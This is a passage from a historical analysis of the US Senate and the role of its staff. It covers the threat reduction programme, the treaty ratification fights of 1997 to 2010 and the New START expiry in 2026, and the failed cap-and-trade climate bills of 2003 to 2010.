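The Senate approved the amendment 98 to 0, and negotiators with the House later cut the sum from $235 million to $201 million. John Glenn voted for it but had a list of complaints, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996). He objected that the amendment treated loose nuclear material as a Russian problem, although Congress's auditors had reported since 1982 that the United States could not properly track the material it exported. He also disliked a clause encouraging Russia to put plutonium to civilian use. Leonard Weiss, who still ran Glenn's staff on the committee, had been making both arguments for most of the time since 1982.

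### When certification stopped the work

Dornan failed to change the wording, but the certifications could still stop projects. A 1995 law required the president to certify that Russia was obeying the treaty against biological weapons or admit that he could not. He could not, so $60 million meant for designing a plant to destroy Russian chemical weapons went to dismantling missiles and bombers instead. In February 1997 the administration refused to certify Belarus because President Alexander Lukashenko had taken over the courts and the press. The last nuclear weapons had left Belarus less than three months earlier, so the United States lost little by refusing. Aides told Newman that the refusal had reassured members that certification was not a formality.

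The conditions did more harm in 2002. The second Bush administration decided it could not certify Russia's commitment to its chemical and biological weapons treaties, and new work stopped for much of the year, only months after the September 2001 attacks had made stolen weapons a national fear. Congress then let the president waive the conditions. Lugar tried for several more years to remove them, and Congress repealed them in 2007. The compromise that helped pass the Act in 1991 had lasted about fifteen years, and for the last five it had mainly caused delay.

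### What the programme destroyed

By April 1997 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent more than 3,300 strategic warheads to Russia, and the programme had helped to eliminate 150 missile silos, 128 submarine launchers and 35 bombers. In an address published in 2016, Lugar gave these totals for the former Soviet Union:

| Weapons | Number |
|---|---|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | 7,601 |
| Nuclear-capable missiles destroyed | 2,366 |
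| Missile launchers destroyed | 674 |
| Bombers destroyed | 155 |
| Submarines destroyed | 33 |

More than three-quarters of the bombers, for example, were eliminated after April 1997, when Nunn had left the Senate and few Americans were thinking about Soviet weapons. If the House had won any of its fights over threat reduction in the 1990s, much of this work might have happened later or not at all.

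The totals overstate what the money achieved. A "deactivated" warhead had been removed from its missile or bomber, but not necessarily dismantled. START I, the strategic arms treaty signed in 1991, already required Russia to destroy many of the launchers, and the Arms Control Association estimated that the programme sped up that work by two years at most. The programme probably mattered more in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which could not afford to dismantle the weapons themselves and wanted something in return for giving them up.

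Kenneth Myers III handled threat reduction for Lugar on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His father, Kenneth Myers Jr., had helped to draft the 1991 Act for Lugar. In 2009 the younger Myers became director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that carried out the programme.

In 2011, as civil war began in Syria, an interagency review found that the United States had no good way to destroy bulk chemical agents in a hostile country. Myers's agency built a portable unit in less than six months. When Syria agreed in 2013 to give up its chemical weapons, no country in the region would accept them, so the agency and other Pentagon offices spent 60 days fitting a system onto a ship. The system destroyed 600 tons of chemicals at sea in 2014. This account comes from Lugar, who was praising a former employee, but the destruction itself is well documented.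 Congress had created the threat reduction programme more than twenty years earlier for the collapsing Soviet Union, and it was ready for this emergency because it still had staff and money.

### Edward Levine and the treaty votes

Edward Levine spent 21 years on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, from 1976 to 1997, and 14 more at Foreign Relations. At Intelligence he served both Republican and Democratic members. According to the Nuclear Security Working Group's *Dr. Edward Levine*, he wrote or co-wrote the committee's assessments of whether the United States could detect cheating on SALT II, the 1987 missile treaty, the limits on underground tests and several other agreements. That question was narrower than whether a treaty was good, and senators on both sides needed the answer. At Foreign Relations he worked for the Democrats, first under Joseph Biden, and played a major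 part in the Senate's work on all three of the treaties below.

The resolution of ratification gave aides their main chance to affect a treaty. The Senate can add a condition by simple majority but needs two-thirds to approve the treaty, so aides may have to accept conditions they dislike from senators whose votes they need. A condition can bind the president but not the other country. When the Senate approved START I in 1992, Biden added a condition that the president seek ways to monitor warheads and nuclear material in any further agreement. Nunn thought the condition premature and argued that it could not cover START II, which was already under negotiation. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised such measures in a START III, but they never concluded the treaty.

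The **Chemical Weapons Convention** bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons and allows inspections at short notice. The first President Bush's administration signed it in January 1993. Jesse Helms, who opposed it, became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two years later. A vote planned for September 1996 was called off when Robert Dole, the Republican candidate for president, announced his opposition to the treaty.

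The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and countries outside it would have no say in how it worked. That deadline made both sides bargain, and Biden, Helms and their aides agreed on 28 conditions. One required a warrant when a site's owner refused an inspection, and another prevented inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country. Helms wanted five more, which Biden thought would wreck the treaty, including one that would have kept the United States out until Russia had joined. The Senate struck out all five and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

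Helms also wanted to close the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had handled treaties since 1961. The week before the vote, Clinton agreed to close it and move its work into the State Department. The White House denied that this was a trade, but the timing makes the denial hard to believe. The agency closed in 1999.

**The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.** Clinton sent the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, to the Senate in September 1997, and Helms refused to act on it. Democrats spent the summer of 1999 demanding a vote, while two Republicans, Jon Kyl of Arizona and Paul Coverdell of Georgia, quietly lined up senators against it. They arranged briefings from former officials who doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Once they had more than the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered the Democrats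 a vote on it within two weeks, and the Democrats accepted before counting how many senators were on their side.

The agreement allowed only one amendment from each party leader, so senators had no time or room for the kind of bargaining that had saved the chemical weapons treaty. By the following week 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a postponement, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused. On 13 October the treaty failed by 48 votes to 51. Even Lugar voted against it, citing doubts about verification and keeping the weapons reliable.

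Levine was as knowledgeable in 1999 as in 1997. With more preparation, the Democrats' aides would probably have warned their leaders to refuse Lott's offer, because the opponents had been organising since the spring and were fairly open about their arguments. Refusing would have avoided a formal defeat, but it is much less likely to have produced 67 votes, given how many Republicans objected to the ban itself.

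### How conditions helped to pass New START

New START, which President Obama signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also restored inspections, which had stopped when START I expired in December 2009. By the time of the vote, the Senate had 58 Democrats and independents, so the treaty needed at least nine Republican votes to reach two-thirds if every senator voted.

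John Kerry, then the Democratic chairman of Foreign Relations, postponed the committee's vote from early August to September to give undecided Republicans more time. Senators sent the administration about 900 written questions, most of which aides would have drafted, and the administration answered them. Levine worked on the treaty for the majority, and Thomas Moore worked on it for Lugar, the senior Republican. Lugar offered a rewritten resolution of ratification, which the committee used as the basis for its own. The committee approved the treaty 14 to 4 on 16 September, with votes from Lugar and two other Republicans, Bob Corker of Tennessee and Johnny Isakson of Georgia.

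The resolution addressed three Republican complaints. It stated that the treaty did not restrict American missile defence deployments, apart from a ban on putting interceptors in launchers built for offensive missiles. The treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more, so the resolution required the president to seek talks on them within a year. Many of the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads were decades old, and Republicans doubted that Obama would pay to replace them. If Congress later provided less money than his ten-year plan called for, the resolution required him to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether the treaty was still in the national interest.

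Kyl had begun that argument before there was a treaty. His national security aide, Tim Morrison, worked on the case against New START. In 2009 Kyl helped add a clause to the defence authorisation bill that required the president to submit a ten-year plan and budget for the nuclear arsenal with any new treaty. Henry Jackson had used a reporting requirement in much the same way in 1982. The clause gave Kyl's side official figures to bargain over, and during 2010 the administration raised its promised funding for the weapons laboratories and factories from $80 billion to about $85 billion.

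Kyl opposed the treaty anyway. But fellow Republican Lamar Alexander, whose state of Tennessee has a large weapons plant, cited the $85 billion plan when he announced he would vote for the treaty. On 22 December the Senate approved it 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour.

| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 74–26 | 48–51 | 71–26 |
| Republicans in favour | 29 | 4 | 13 |
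| Committee chairman | Opposed | Opposed | In favour |
| Preparation | Months of bargaining before a fixed deadline | Twelve days between agreement and vote | Seven months in the Senate |
| Conditions | 28 agreed between the parties | No negotiated package | Agreed by Kerry and Lugar, then amended |

The conditions only partly explain why the Senate approved New START and rejected the test ban. Opponents of New START called it a modest treaty, and nearly every living former secretary of state supported it, while the test ban would have permanently ended the nuclear testing that the weapons laboratories had relied on. Still, Alexander's vote for New START resulted directly from a bargain that aides on both sides had spent a year preparing. The condition on short-range weapons achieved less, because Obama sought talks but Russia was not interested.

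Some of the aides who opposed these treaties later had more power over arms control than Levine did. Marshall Billingslea, who handled arms control for Helms in the late 1990s, became President Trump's arms control envoy in 2020. Morrison ran the White House office on weapons of mass destruction when Trump announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

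### What was lost after 2010

Nunn's retirement at the start of 1997 hurt threat reduction less than his allies had feared. That year a Senate subcommittee chairman proposed cutting $60 million from threat reduction and $25 million from protecting nuclear material. Lugar, Domenici and two Democrats restored all of the money on the Senate floor, then got the House to drop a larger cut during conference negotiations. Threat reduction still had the support of Lugar, Nunn's Republican partner; Domenici, a Republican with a nuclear laboratory in his state; and aides who knew the budget.

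No similar arrangement existed when Lugar left. He lost the Republican primary in May 2012 to Richard Mourdock, who attacked him for working with Democrats, and he left the Senate in January 2013. Levine had retired in 2011. Lugar later warned that Congress and the agencies "lose their institutional memory through attrition and turnover." Staff could not have saved his seat, but his office and the committee might have done more before he left to find another Republican senator to take over the subject.

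The 1992 agreement with Russia ended soon afterwards. Lugar went to Moscow in August 2012 to argue for an extension, but in October Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on the old terms. The Russian government could now afford to do the work itself, and it had always disliked the clauses that protected American contractors from lawsuits. When the agreement expired in June 2013, a narrower one continued some work on nuclear material but ended American help with missiles and chemical weapons. Russia stopped most of the remaining work at the end of 2014, after annexing Crimea. Easier liability terms might have preserved a little more of the work for a time. But Congress had designed the programme for a Russian government that wanted help, and American aides could not have made up for the loss of that willingness.

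New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Biden had used it in 2021, although Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that the treaty expired after Trump declined to extend it. Russia had suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023. Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two governments worked on a replacement. Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

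Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of those six months, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant was reporting that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

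Senate staff probably could not have prevented the expiry. A replacement treaty needed a president who wanted one, a Russian government willing to readmit inspectors, and the votes of 67 senators. Aides could have prepared the Senate for such a treaty but not negotiated it.

The officials who negotiate treaties were also leaving. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed more than a thousand people in one day. It also merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus and, according to Legis1, cut the staff under its senior arms control official by about 22%. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks at Hearing on State Department Reforms* records that Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, protested within days. But Republicans controlled the committee, and Democrats could not stop the cuts.

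The committee held its hearing on arms control and the reorganisation on 24 March 2026, more than eight months after the dismissals. The only witness was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible. The United States was at war with Iran, and Shaheen's prepared remarks dealt largely with American munitions stocks and aid to Ukraine, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks at Hearing on Arms Control*. She also asked DiNanno how Washington could remain credible without limits or inspections. Legis1 reports that she told him that holding out for ideal terms as the situation got worse was "not a plan". The chairman, Jim Risch of Idaho, had already said that the Cold War approach to arms control was dead.

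Congressional staff had a better chance of preventing this loss than any of the others. Most of the department's arms control bureaus have no basis in statute, so a secretary of state can merge or close them without asking Congress. Aides had more than 25 years after the old arms control agency closed to write minimum duties and staffing into law, and the years around New START, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, were a good time to try. A law would not have fully protected the bureaus, since Congress created a separate assistant secretary for verification in 1999, at Helms's urging, and the department has merged that bureau too. But it would have given senators a requirement to enforce before the specialists left. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists "trained personnel, organizational routines, and professional relationships"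 among the things the government has lost. The government will need all of them if the Shenzhen dialogue turns into negotiations.

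## The cap-and-trade bills, 1997 to 2010

In July 1997 governments were less than five months from agreeing the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits only for rich countries. Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, proposed a resolution against signing any agreement that bound the United States without also committing developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records that the Senate adopted it on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting. Like Henry Jackson's amendment of 1972, the resolution had no legal force and was very hard to vote against. Even John Kerry, who wanted a climate treaty, voted for it. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March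 2001.

Anyone who wanted limits on carbon dioxide now had to pass them as an ordinary law. The acid rain programme of 1990 was the obvious model because it had worked cheaply and both parties had voted for it. But it covered only power plants, and carbon dioxide comes from almost every business and household in the country.

### Lieberman's bills, 2003 to 2008

Tim Profeta became environmental counsel to Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, in August 2000. He had degrees in law and environmental management, according to the Nicholas School of the Environment's *Bio of Timothy Profeta*. *Pragmatic Problem Solver* (Yeoman, 2009) calls him the principal architect of the Climate Stewardship Act, which Lieberman sponsored with John McCain, an Arizona Republican. Profeta worked out the text with McCain's staff and recruited supporters outside Congress. By the time the Senate voted in 2003,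 the supporters included 155 mayors, the National Farmers Union, the ski industry and the appliance maker Maytag, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003).

The bill covered power plants, industry, transport and large commercial buildings, which together produced 85% of American greenhouse gases. The first version would have returned their emissions to the 2000 level by 2010 and to the 1990 level by 2016. To attract more senators, the sponsors dropped the second step before the vote. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Climate Stewardship Act of 2003* (2003), Dianne Feinstein of California pointed out that a recession had already brought emissions back to about the 2000 level, so the 2010 target would require little further reduction.

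James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the environment committee, would not send the bill to the floor. So in July 2003 McCain and Lieberman refused to let the Senate's energy bill go to conference until they were promised a vote, as the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming* explains. Environmental Defense (2003), the campaign group that had helped design the acid rain programme, thanked both senators' staffs for securing the promise. Nobody expected the bill to pass, and the New York Times reported that week that the sponsors mainly wanted to make senators take a position.

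On 30 October the bill lost by 43 votes to 55. According to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003), 36 Democrats and six Republicans voted for it, and 10 Democrats and 45 Republicans voted against. Jim Jeffords of Vermont, an independent, cast the other vote in favor. Public worry about warming was then near its low point, and supporters took the result as a hopeful start. But they were still 17 votes short of the 60 that a contested bill needs, even though this one would have required very little.

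For the second attempt, in June 2005, McCain added subsidies for new nuclear reactors, hoping to win Republican votes. The bill did worse than the first, losing 38 to 60. Several Democrats who disliked nuclear power withdrew their support, and no group of Republicans replaced them. Profeta left that month to run a new environmental policy institute at Duke University.

David McIntosh took over the issue for Lieberman, and Joseph Goffman, the lead aide on the acid rain title in 1990, worked with him on the next bill. The new Republican sponsor was John Warner of Virginia. Lieberman-Warner was far more ambitious than its predecessors, requiring cuts of 19% below the 2005 level by 2020 and about 70% by 2050. Companies feared sudden jumps in allowance prices, so the bill set up a board that could let them borrow more allowances from future years. Profeta had stopped working on the legislation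 two years earlier, but this idea came from his institute at Duke. Warner and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already sponsored it as a separate bill.

The Democrats had won the Senate in 2006, and Barbara Boxer of California now chaired the environment committee. In December 2007 the committee approved Lieberman-Warner, the first climate bill to get through a congressional committee, according to *Comprehensive Federal Legislation to Regulate Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mounteer, 2009). On 2 June 2008 senators voted 74 to 14 to take it up. Two days later Republicans made the clerks read Boxer's revised text aloud, which took eight hours. On 6 June the vote to cut off debate was 48 to 36, 12 short of the 60 needed, and the Democrats withdrew the bill.

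Supporters said that at least six absent senators would have voted with them, for a total of 54. But the vote was on ending debate, and several senators who wanted the process to continue did not want the bill. Ten Democrats, mostly from industrial and farm states, wrote to their leaders that they could not support it as it stood. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) calls the supporters' arithmetic "whistling in the dark."

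The opponents had specialists too. Andrew Wheeler, who later headed the EPA, went to work for Inhofe in 1995 and led the environment committee's Republican staff from 2003 to 2009, a period that covered all three of Lieberman's bills. Marc Morano joined the staff as communications director in 2006. In December 2007 he published a report listing more than 400 people it described as prominent scientists who disputed that humans were causing dangerous warming. Many had never worked on climate, but the list gave senators an official document to quote. Conservative think tanks supplied much more material of this kind. Skocpol cites a count of 141 books sceptical of environmental problems, 130 of them linked to such think tanks.

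Wheeler's side also had an easier job. McIntosh and Goffman had to find a division of costs that 60 senators could accept, while their opponents needed only 41 senators to block a bill and didn't have to write one. They could often win those votes with a frightening estimate. The National Association of Manufacturers predicted that Lieberman-Warner would eliminate up to 1.8 million jobs by 2020 and raise electricity prices by 33%, and anyone who wanted to rebut those figures had to explain an economic model.

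### The House bill of 2009

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, had introduced climate bills in 1992 and 2006. Phil Barnett, his senior aide, had worked for him since 1989 and helped negotiate the 1990 Clean Air Act. In November 2008 Waxman took the chairmanship of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had protected the car industry for decades. Dingell's staff had just published a long cap-and-trade draft.

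Companies and environmental groups had also been preparing. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of the Environmental Defense Fund and several similar organisations. They spent two years bargaining over the details of a cap-and-trade law and published the result on 15 January 2009. So when Waxman's staff started writing a bill that month, they could draw on the acid rain law, Lieberman's texts, Dingell's draft and a scheme that some large polluters had already accepted.

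Barnett directed the committee's staff. The other House aides who wrote the bill included Greg Dotson, Lorie Schmidt, Michael Goo and Alexandra Teitz. Barnett told Reilly and Bogardus (2016), in *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves*, that they worked on it for six months, "seven days a week, long hours." They spent most of that time combining existing ideas and finding out what each member of the House would need in return for a vote. (The article places Dotson on a Senate committee, but he was working for Waxman in the House.)

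Waxman and his co-sponsor, Edward Markey of Massachusetts, released a draft on 31 March. It covered sources of 85% of American emissions and would have cut those emissions by 83% by 2050. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation*, the draft did not say who would get the allowances, which were the most valuable thing in the bill. The government would issue roughly five billion a year, worth $75 billion at $15 each. The roughly nine million issued under the acid rain law were worth about $1.3 billion at $150 each. Waxman could still bargain with all of the new allowances because the draft had not assigned them.

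Over the next three months he and his staff traded them away, along with parts of the target and the rules on offsets. An offset is an emissions reduction made outside the cap, for example by a farmer who changes how he ploughs. A polluter can buy one in place of an allowance.

| Member | Interest in the district | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rick Boucher, Virginia | Coal and coal-fired power | Cut required by 2020 reduced from 20% to 17%; about 35% of allowances for electricity customers |
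| Gene Green, Texas | Oil refining | 2% of allowances for refiners |
| Mike Doyle, Pennsylvania | Steel and other industries that compete with imports | Up to 15% of allowances as rebates |
| John Dingell, Michigan | Carmakers | 3% of allowances towards electric and other advanced cars |
| Collin Peterson, Minnesota | Farming | Agriculture Department, instead of the EPA, to approve farm offsets |

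All five voted for the bill. It passed the House on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. If four of those Republicans had voted against it, the bill would have failed.

The result was a weaker sign of support in the Senate than it seemed. Mounteer points out that all eight Republicans came from states where both senators were Democrats who already strongly supported cap-and-trade, so their votes did not show that any new senator could be won over. The concessions to coal and farming had also gained only limited support from members who represented those industries.

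The table shows how the main terms changed from bill to bill. Percentages are emissions cuts below the 2005 level by 2020, unless the table gives another date.

| Bill | Target | Offsets allowed | Protection against high prices | Free allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCain-Lieberman, 2003 | 2000 level by 2010 | Up to 15% of what a company owed | Very little | Commerce secretary to decide |
| Lieberman-Warner, 2008 | 19% | Up to about 30%, half of it foreign | Board could allow more borrowing | Most at first, with growing auctions |
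| Waxman-Markey, draft | 20% | 2 billion tons a year; five tons counted as four | Reserve of extra allowances | Not stated |
| Waxman-Markey, as passed | 17% | 2 billion tons a year; domestic tons counted in full | Reserve of extra allowances | About 85% at first |
| Kerry-Boxer, 2009 | 20% | 2 billion tons a year, mostly domestic | Reserve of extra allowances | Similar to the House bill |
| Kerry-Lieberman, 2010 | 17% | 2 billion tons a year, mostly domestic | Price kept between $12 and $25 at first | Most at first; utilities' share ending by 2030 |

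Two billion tons of offsets was well over a third of the yearly cap, so if enough cheap offsets had been available, American companies could have met the early targets while cutting their own emissions very little.

### How free allowances protected electricity customers

The largest group of free allowances in the House bill went to local electricity distributors, the companies that deliver power and charge customers for it, rather than to power plants. This choice drew on experience in Europe, where power companies had received free allowances, raised their prices as if they had paid for them, and kept the extra revenue. American states regulate what local distributors charge, and the bill required distributors to use the allowances for their customers' benefit. Half of these allowances were divided according to the past emissions from each distributor's electricity, and half according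 to how much electricity it sold.

Take two imaginary distributors, each selling 10 million megawatt-hours a year. Coalville's electricity causes 9 million tons of carbon dioxide and Riverton's, which comes largely from dams, causes 3 million. Allowances cost $20, and power plants pass on the whole cost. Suppose the government gives the two distributors 10 million free allowances between them. Coalville causes 9 of every 12 tons and makes half of the sales, so it gets

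5,000,000 × 9/12 + 5,000,000 × 1/2 = 6,250,000 allowances.

Riverton gets

5,000,000 × 3/12 + 5,000,000 × 1/2 = 3,750,000 allowances.

Both sell their allowances to power plants and credit the money to their customers.

| | Coalville | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cost in the price of electricity | $180 million | $60 million |
| Value of free allowances | $125 million | $75 million |
| Net effect on customers | pay $55 million | gain $15 million |
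| Household using 10 megawatt-hours a year, without free allowances | pays $180 | pays $60 |
| The same household with them | pays $55 | gains $15 |

The free allowances remove more than two-thirds of the cost in Coalville without raising emissions, because the total number of allowances stays the same. But Riverton makes a profit while Coalville still pays, and a senator from a coal state could fairly complain that the formula sent money to the coasts. Dividing all the allowances by past emissions would have left households paying $30 in Coalville and $10 in Riverton, but members from cleaner states would have had less reason to vote for the bill.

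The protection was also temporary, since the electricity customers' share was due to shrink from 2026 and disappear by 2030. Few people would have noticed the protection, because a Coalville household would have seen a slightly higher electricity bill with a credit on it, and no sign that the bill could have been $125 higher.

Official estimates put the cost of the whole House bill at less than 50 cents per household per day. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said it would eventually reach $11.78 per household per day. Opponents called the policy "cap and tax". In May 2009, only 24% of respondents in one national poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

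### Kerry, Boxer, Graham and Lieberman

Lieberman had meanwhile lost McCain as a partner. Early in 2009 his newest aide, Danielle Rosengarten, worked with McCain's office on another joint bill, and by late January they had settled nearly all the details. Then J. D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host, began talking about running against McCain in the Republican primary. By the end of February McCain had backed out. This account comes from *As the World Burns* (Lizza 2010), a New Yorker article based largely on interviews with the aides involved. It is the best record of the Senate talks, though those aides had reason to blame the White House and Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader.

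Over the spring and summer, Lieberman and his staff met 40 senators or their aides. After each meeting, Rosengarten wrote down what the senator wanted most. Debbie Stabenow of Michigan wanted the Agriculture Department to have a say over farm offsets. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas wanted protection for an oil refiner in her state. Evan Bayh of Indiana, where coal supplied 94% of the electricity, held up a map showing how much each state depended on coal.

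Kerry first worked with Boxer on a bill, introduced in September, that was close to Waxman-Markey but raised the 2020 target back to 20%. Republicans on the environment committee, where Inhofe was now the ranking member, demanded a fuller economic analysis from the EPA and boycotted the markup. The committee's rules did not let the Democrats vote on amendments without them, so Boxer could not find out which changes would win votes. On 5 November the Democrats approved the bill unamended, 11 to 1, with Max Baucus of Montana voting against it.

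By then Kerry had found another partner, Graham, through a lunch between two aides. In August Rosengarten told Kathleen Frangione, who handled climate for Kerry, that Graham would have backed Lieberman's 2007 bill if it had contained the nuclear provisions Rosengarten had just drafted with Graham's aide, Matthew Rimkunas. She had heard this from Rimkunas. Within days Kerry and Graham were negotiating. Graham would support a cap in return for nuclear subsidies, more offshore drilling and an end to the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases, a power that came from the open-ended wording of the 1970 Clean Air Act. Lieberman joined them in October.

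The three senators tried trading with individual Republicans. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, whom Graham asked to write the drilling section, wanted to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil companies. Olympia Snowe of Maine made a new request at each meeting and never promised a vote. George LeMieux of Florida told them in December that he could not be publicly linked to the bill, because the governor who had appointed him was in a difficult primary. To win over Susan Collins, who had a rival bill with the Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, aides to Graham and Lieberman planned to copy part of her text and then quietly remove it before the bill reached the floor. Collins did not change her position. If she had, and had then discovered the plan, she and others would probably not have trusted those offices again.

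In early 2010 they turned to industry, reasoning that Republicans would follow the companies, and had much more success. Rosengarten and two lobbyists for the US Chamber of Commerce wrote the clause removing the EPA's authority. The gas investor T. Boone Pickens, who had helped pay for advertisements attacking Kerry's war record in 2004, got subsidies for gas-powered vehicles. Three large oil companies would be allowed to pay a fee tied to the carbon price instead of buying allowances on the open market. In return, the companies were to keep the rest of the industry quiet for about six weeks.

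The White House repeatedly gave away concessions that the senators wanted to trade. In February its budget offered $54.5 billion in loan guarantees for nuclear plants. The EPA promised to delay its carbon rules until 2011. On 31 March Obama opened large areas of the coast to drilling without first telling the senators. On 15 April Fox News, citing administration officials, reported that the White House opposed a petrol tax proposed by Graham. The measure was a fee that Lieberman had suggested, and the senators had already replaced it.

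Five days later Kerry told Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, that five Republicans were ready to vote for the bill: Graham, Collins, Snowe, LeMieux and Scott Brown of Massachusetts. Judging by Lizza's account, only Graham had agreed to anything. Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) argues that the magazine's own reporting shows that only a miracle could have got the bill through the Senate, although the magazine called it the best chance to deal with climate change.

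In the last week the concessions came faster. Graham demanded $8 billion for highways, and Rosengarten found the money by adjusting a spreadsheet. The electric utilities' association, which had already won free allowances through 2030, asked for another billion dollars' worth and a three-year delay. The senators agreed to nearly all of it within minutes. Their three aides, who knew the value of every item in the bill, took them aside and objected, but the senators answered that they could not take back an offer they had made.

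Reid then announced that he would take up immigration first, although no immigration bill existed. On Saturday 24 April Graham left the talks. His office publicly blamed immigration, but his legislative director told Lieberman's staff that Reid had refused to give Graham political cover on the oil companies' fee. The Deepwater Horizon rig had exploded on 20 April, and oil was now spreading through the Gulf of Mexico. Kerry and Lieberman published their bill in May. It still expanded offshore drilling, a provision written to please Republicans who were no longer taking part. They then tried narrowing the bill to power plants, but Reid gave up on it in July without a vote.

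### Why the Senate did not pass a bill

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, offers the best-known explanation. She argues that the environmental groups in USCAP relied on private bargains with business and had no organised public support to fall back on. The bargaining also favoured business, because a company could negotiate inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to reaching an agreement, so they kept making concessions.

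She compares this with the campaign for Obama's health care law. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had $47 million and a plan for all 50 states, and it pressed members of Congress in their own districts. On the climate side, Al Gore's organisation alone spent $80 million to $100 million a year, and a second group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate talks. But the advertisements asked people to care about climate in general, and no comparable network pressed senators to finish a particular bill. When health reform nearly collapsed in January 2010, thousands of people were ready to demand that Democrats pass it, but nothing similar happened for the climate bill in April.

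Pooley, in *Why the climate bill failed*, replies that USCAP was the most effective part of the campaign and the main reason the bill passed the House. He argues that the 2008 election had created an opportunity and there was no time to build a grassroots movement first. He calls the problem "execution, not strategy." Pooley had written a sympathetic book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, so he was defending his employer. But he is right that the campaign also had local organisers. Skocpol herself reports about 200 in 28 states, although they started only after the House vote.

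The recession probably reduced support for the 2010 bill, but there had never been 60 votes for it. Unemployment was close to 10% for most of the Senate talks, so a bill that raised energy prices was easy to attack. Skocpol counters that the health law passed in the same recession. This comparison is a bit unfair, because the health law would soon give insurance to millions of people, while the climate bill's benefit, a cooler planet, was decades away. The earlier votes are better evidence, because in 2003 and 2005 the economy was growing and the bills were weak, yet they got only 43 and 38 votes.

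Markey blames the long fight over health care for the bill's loss of momentum, and Pooley blames the bill's failure on Obama's decision to put health care first. The health debate occupied the Senate until the end of 2009. Soon afterwards Scott Brown won Edward Kennedy's old seat, which reduced the Democrats from 60 votes to 59. But while all 60 members of the Democratic caucus had voted for health reform, no one thought they would all vote for a carbon cap. McCain had also withdrawn by the end of February 2009, before the health fight began in earnest. Taking up climate first might have spared the bill some of the hostility that built up that summer, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, filled members' public meetings, but it would still have needed several Republican votes.

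Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame for the Death of the Climate Bill?* attributes the bill's failure mainly to structural causes such as the Senate's 60-vote rule. In April 2009 senators voted 67 to 31 against using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a majority, for climate legislation. Skocpol notes in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats were among the 67. They were protecting themselves from having to cast a deciding vote. Their votes undercut the claim by Joe Romm, a climate blogger, that the bill had 51 votes and that Obama could have used reconciliation to pass it.

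A Senate cap-and-trade bill may not have had 51 votes either. About one in six House Democrats voted against Waxman-Markey. The same rate among the 59 Senate Democrats would have left 49 in favor, and coal and farm states have more weight in the Senate than in the House. The 60-vote rule made passage impossible without Republicans, but even without the rule the vote would have been very close at best.

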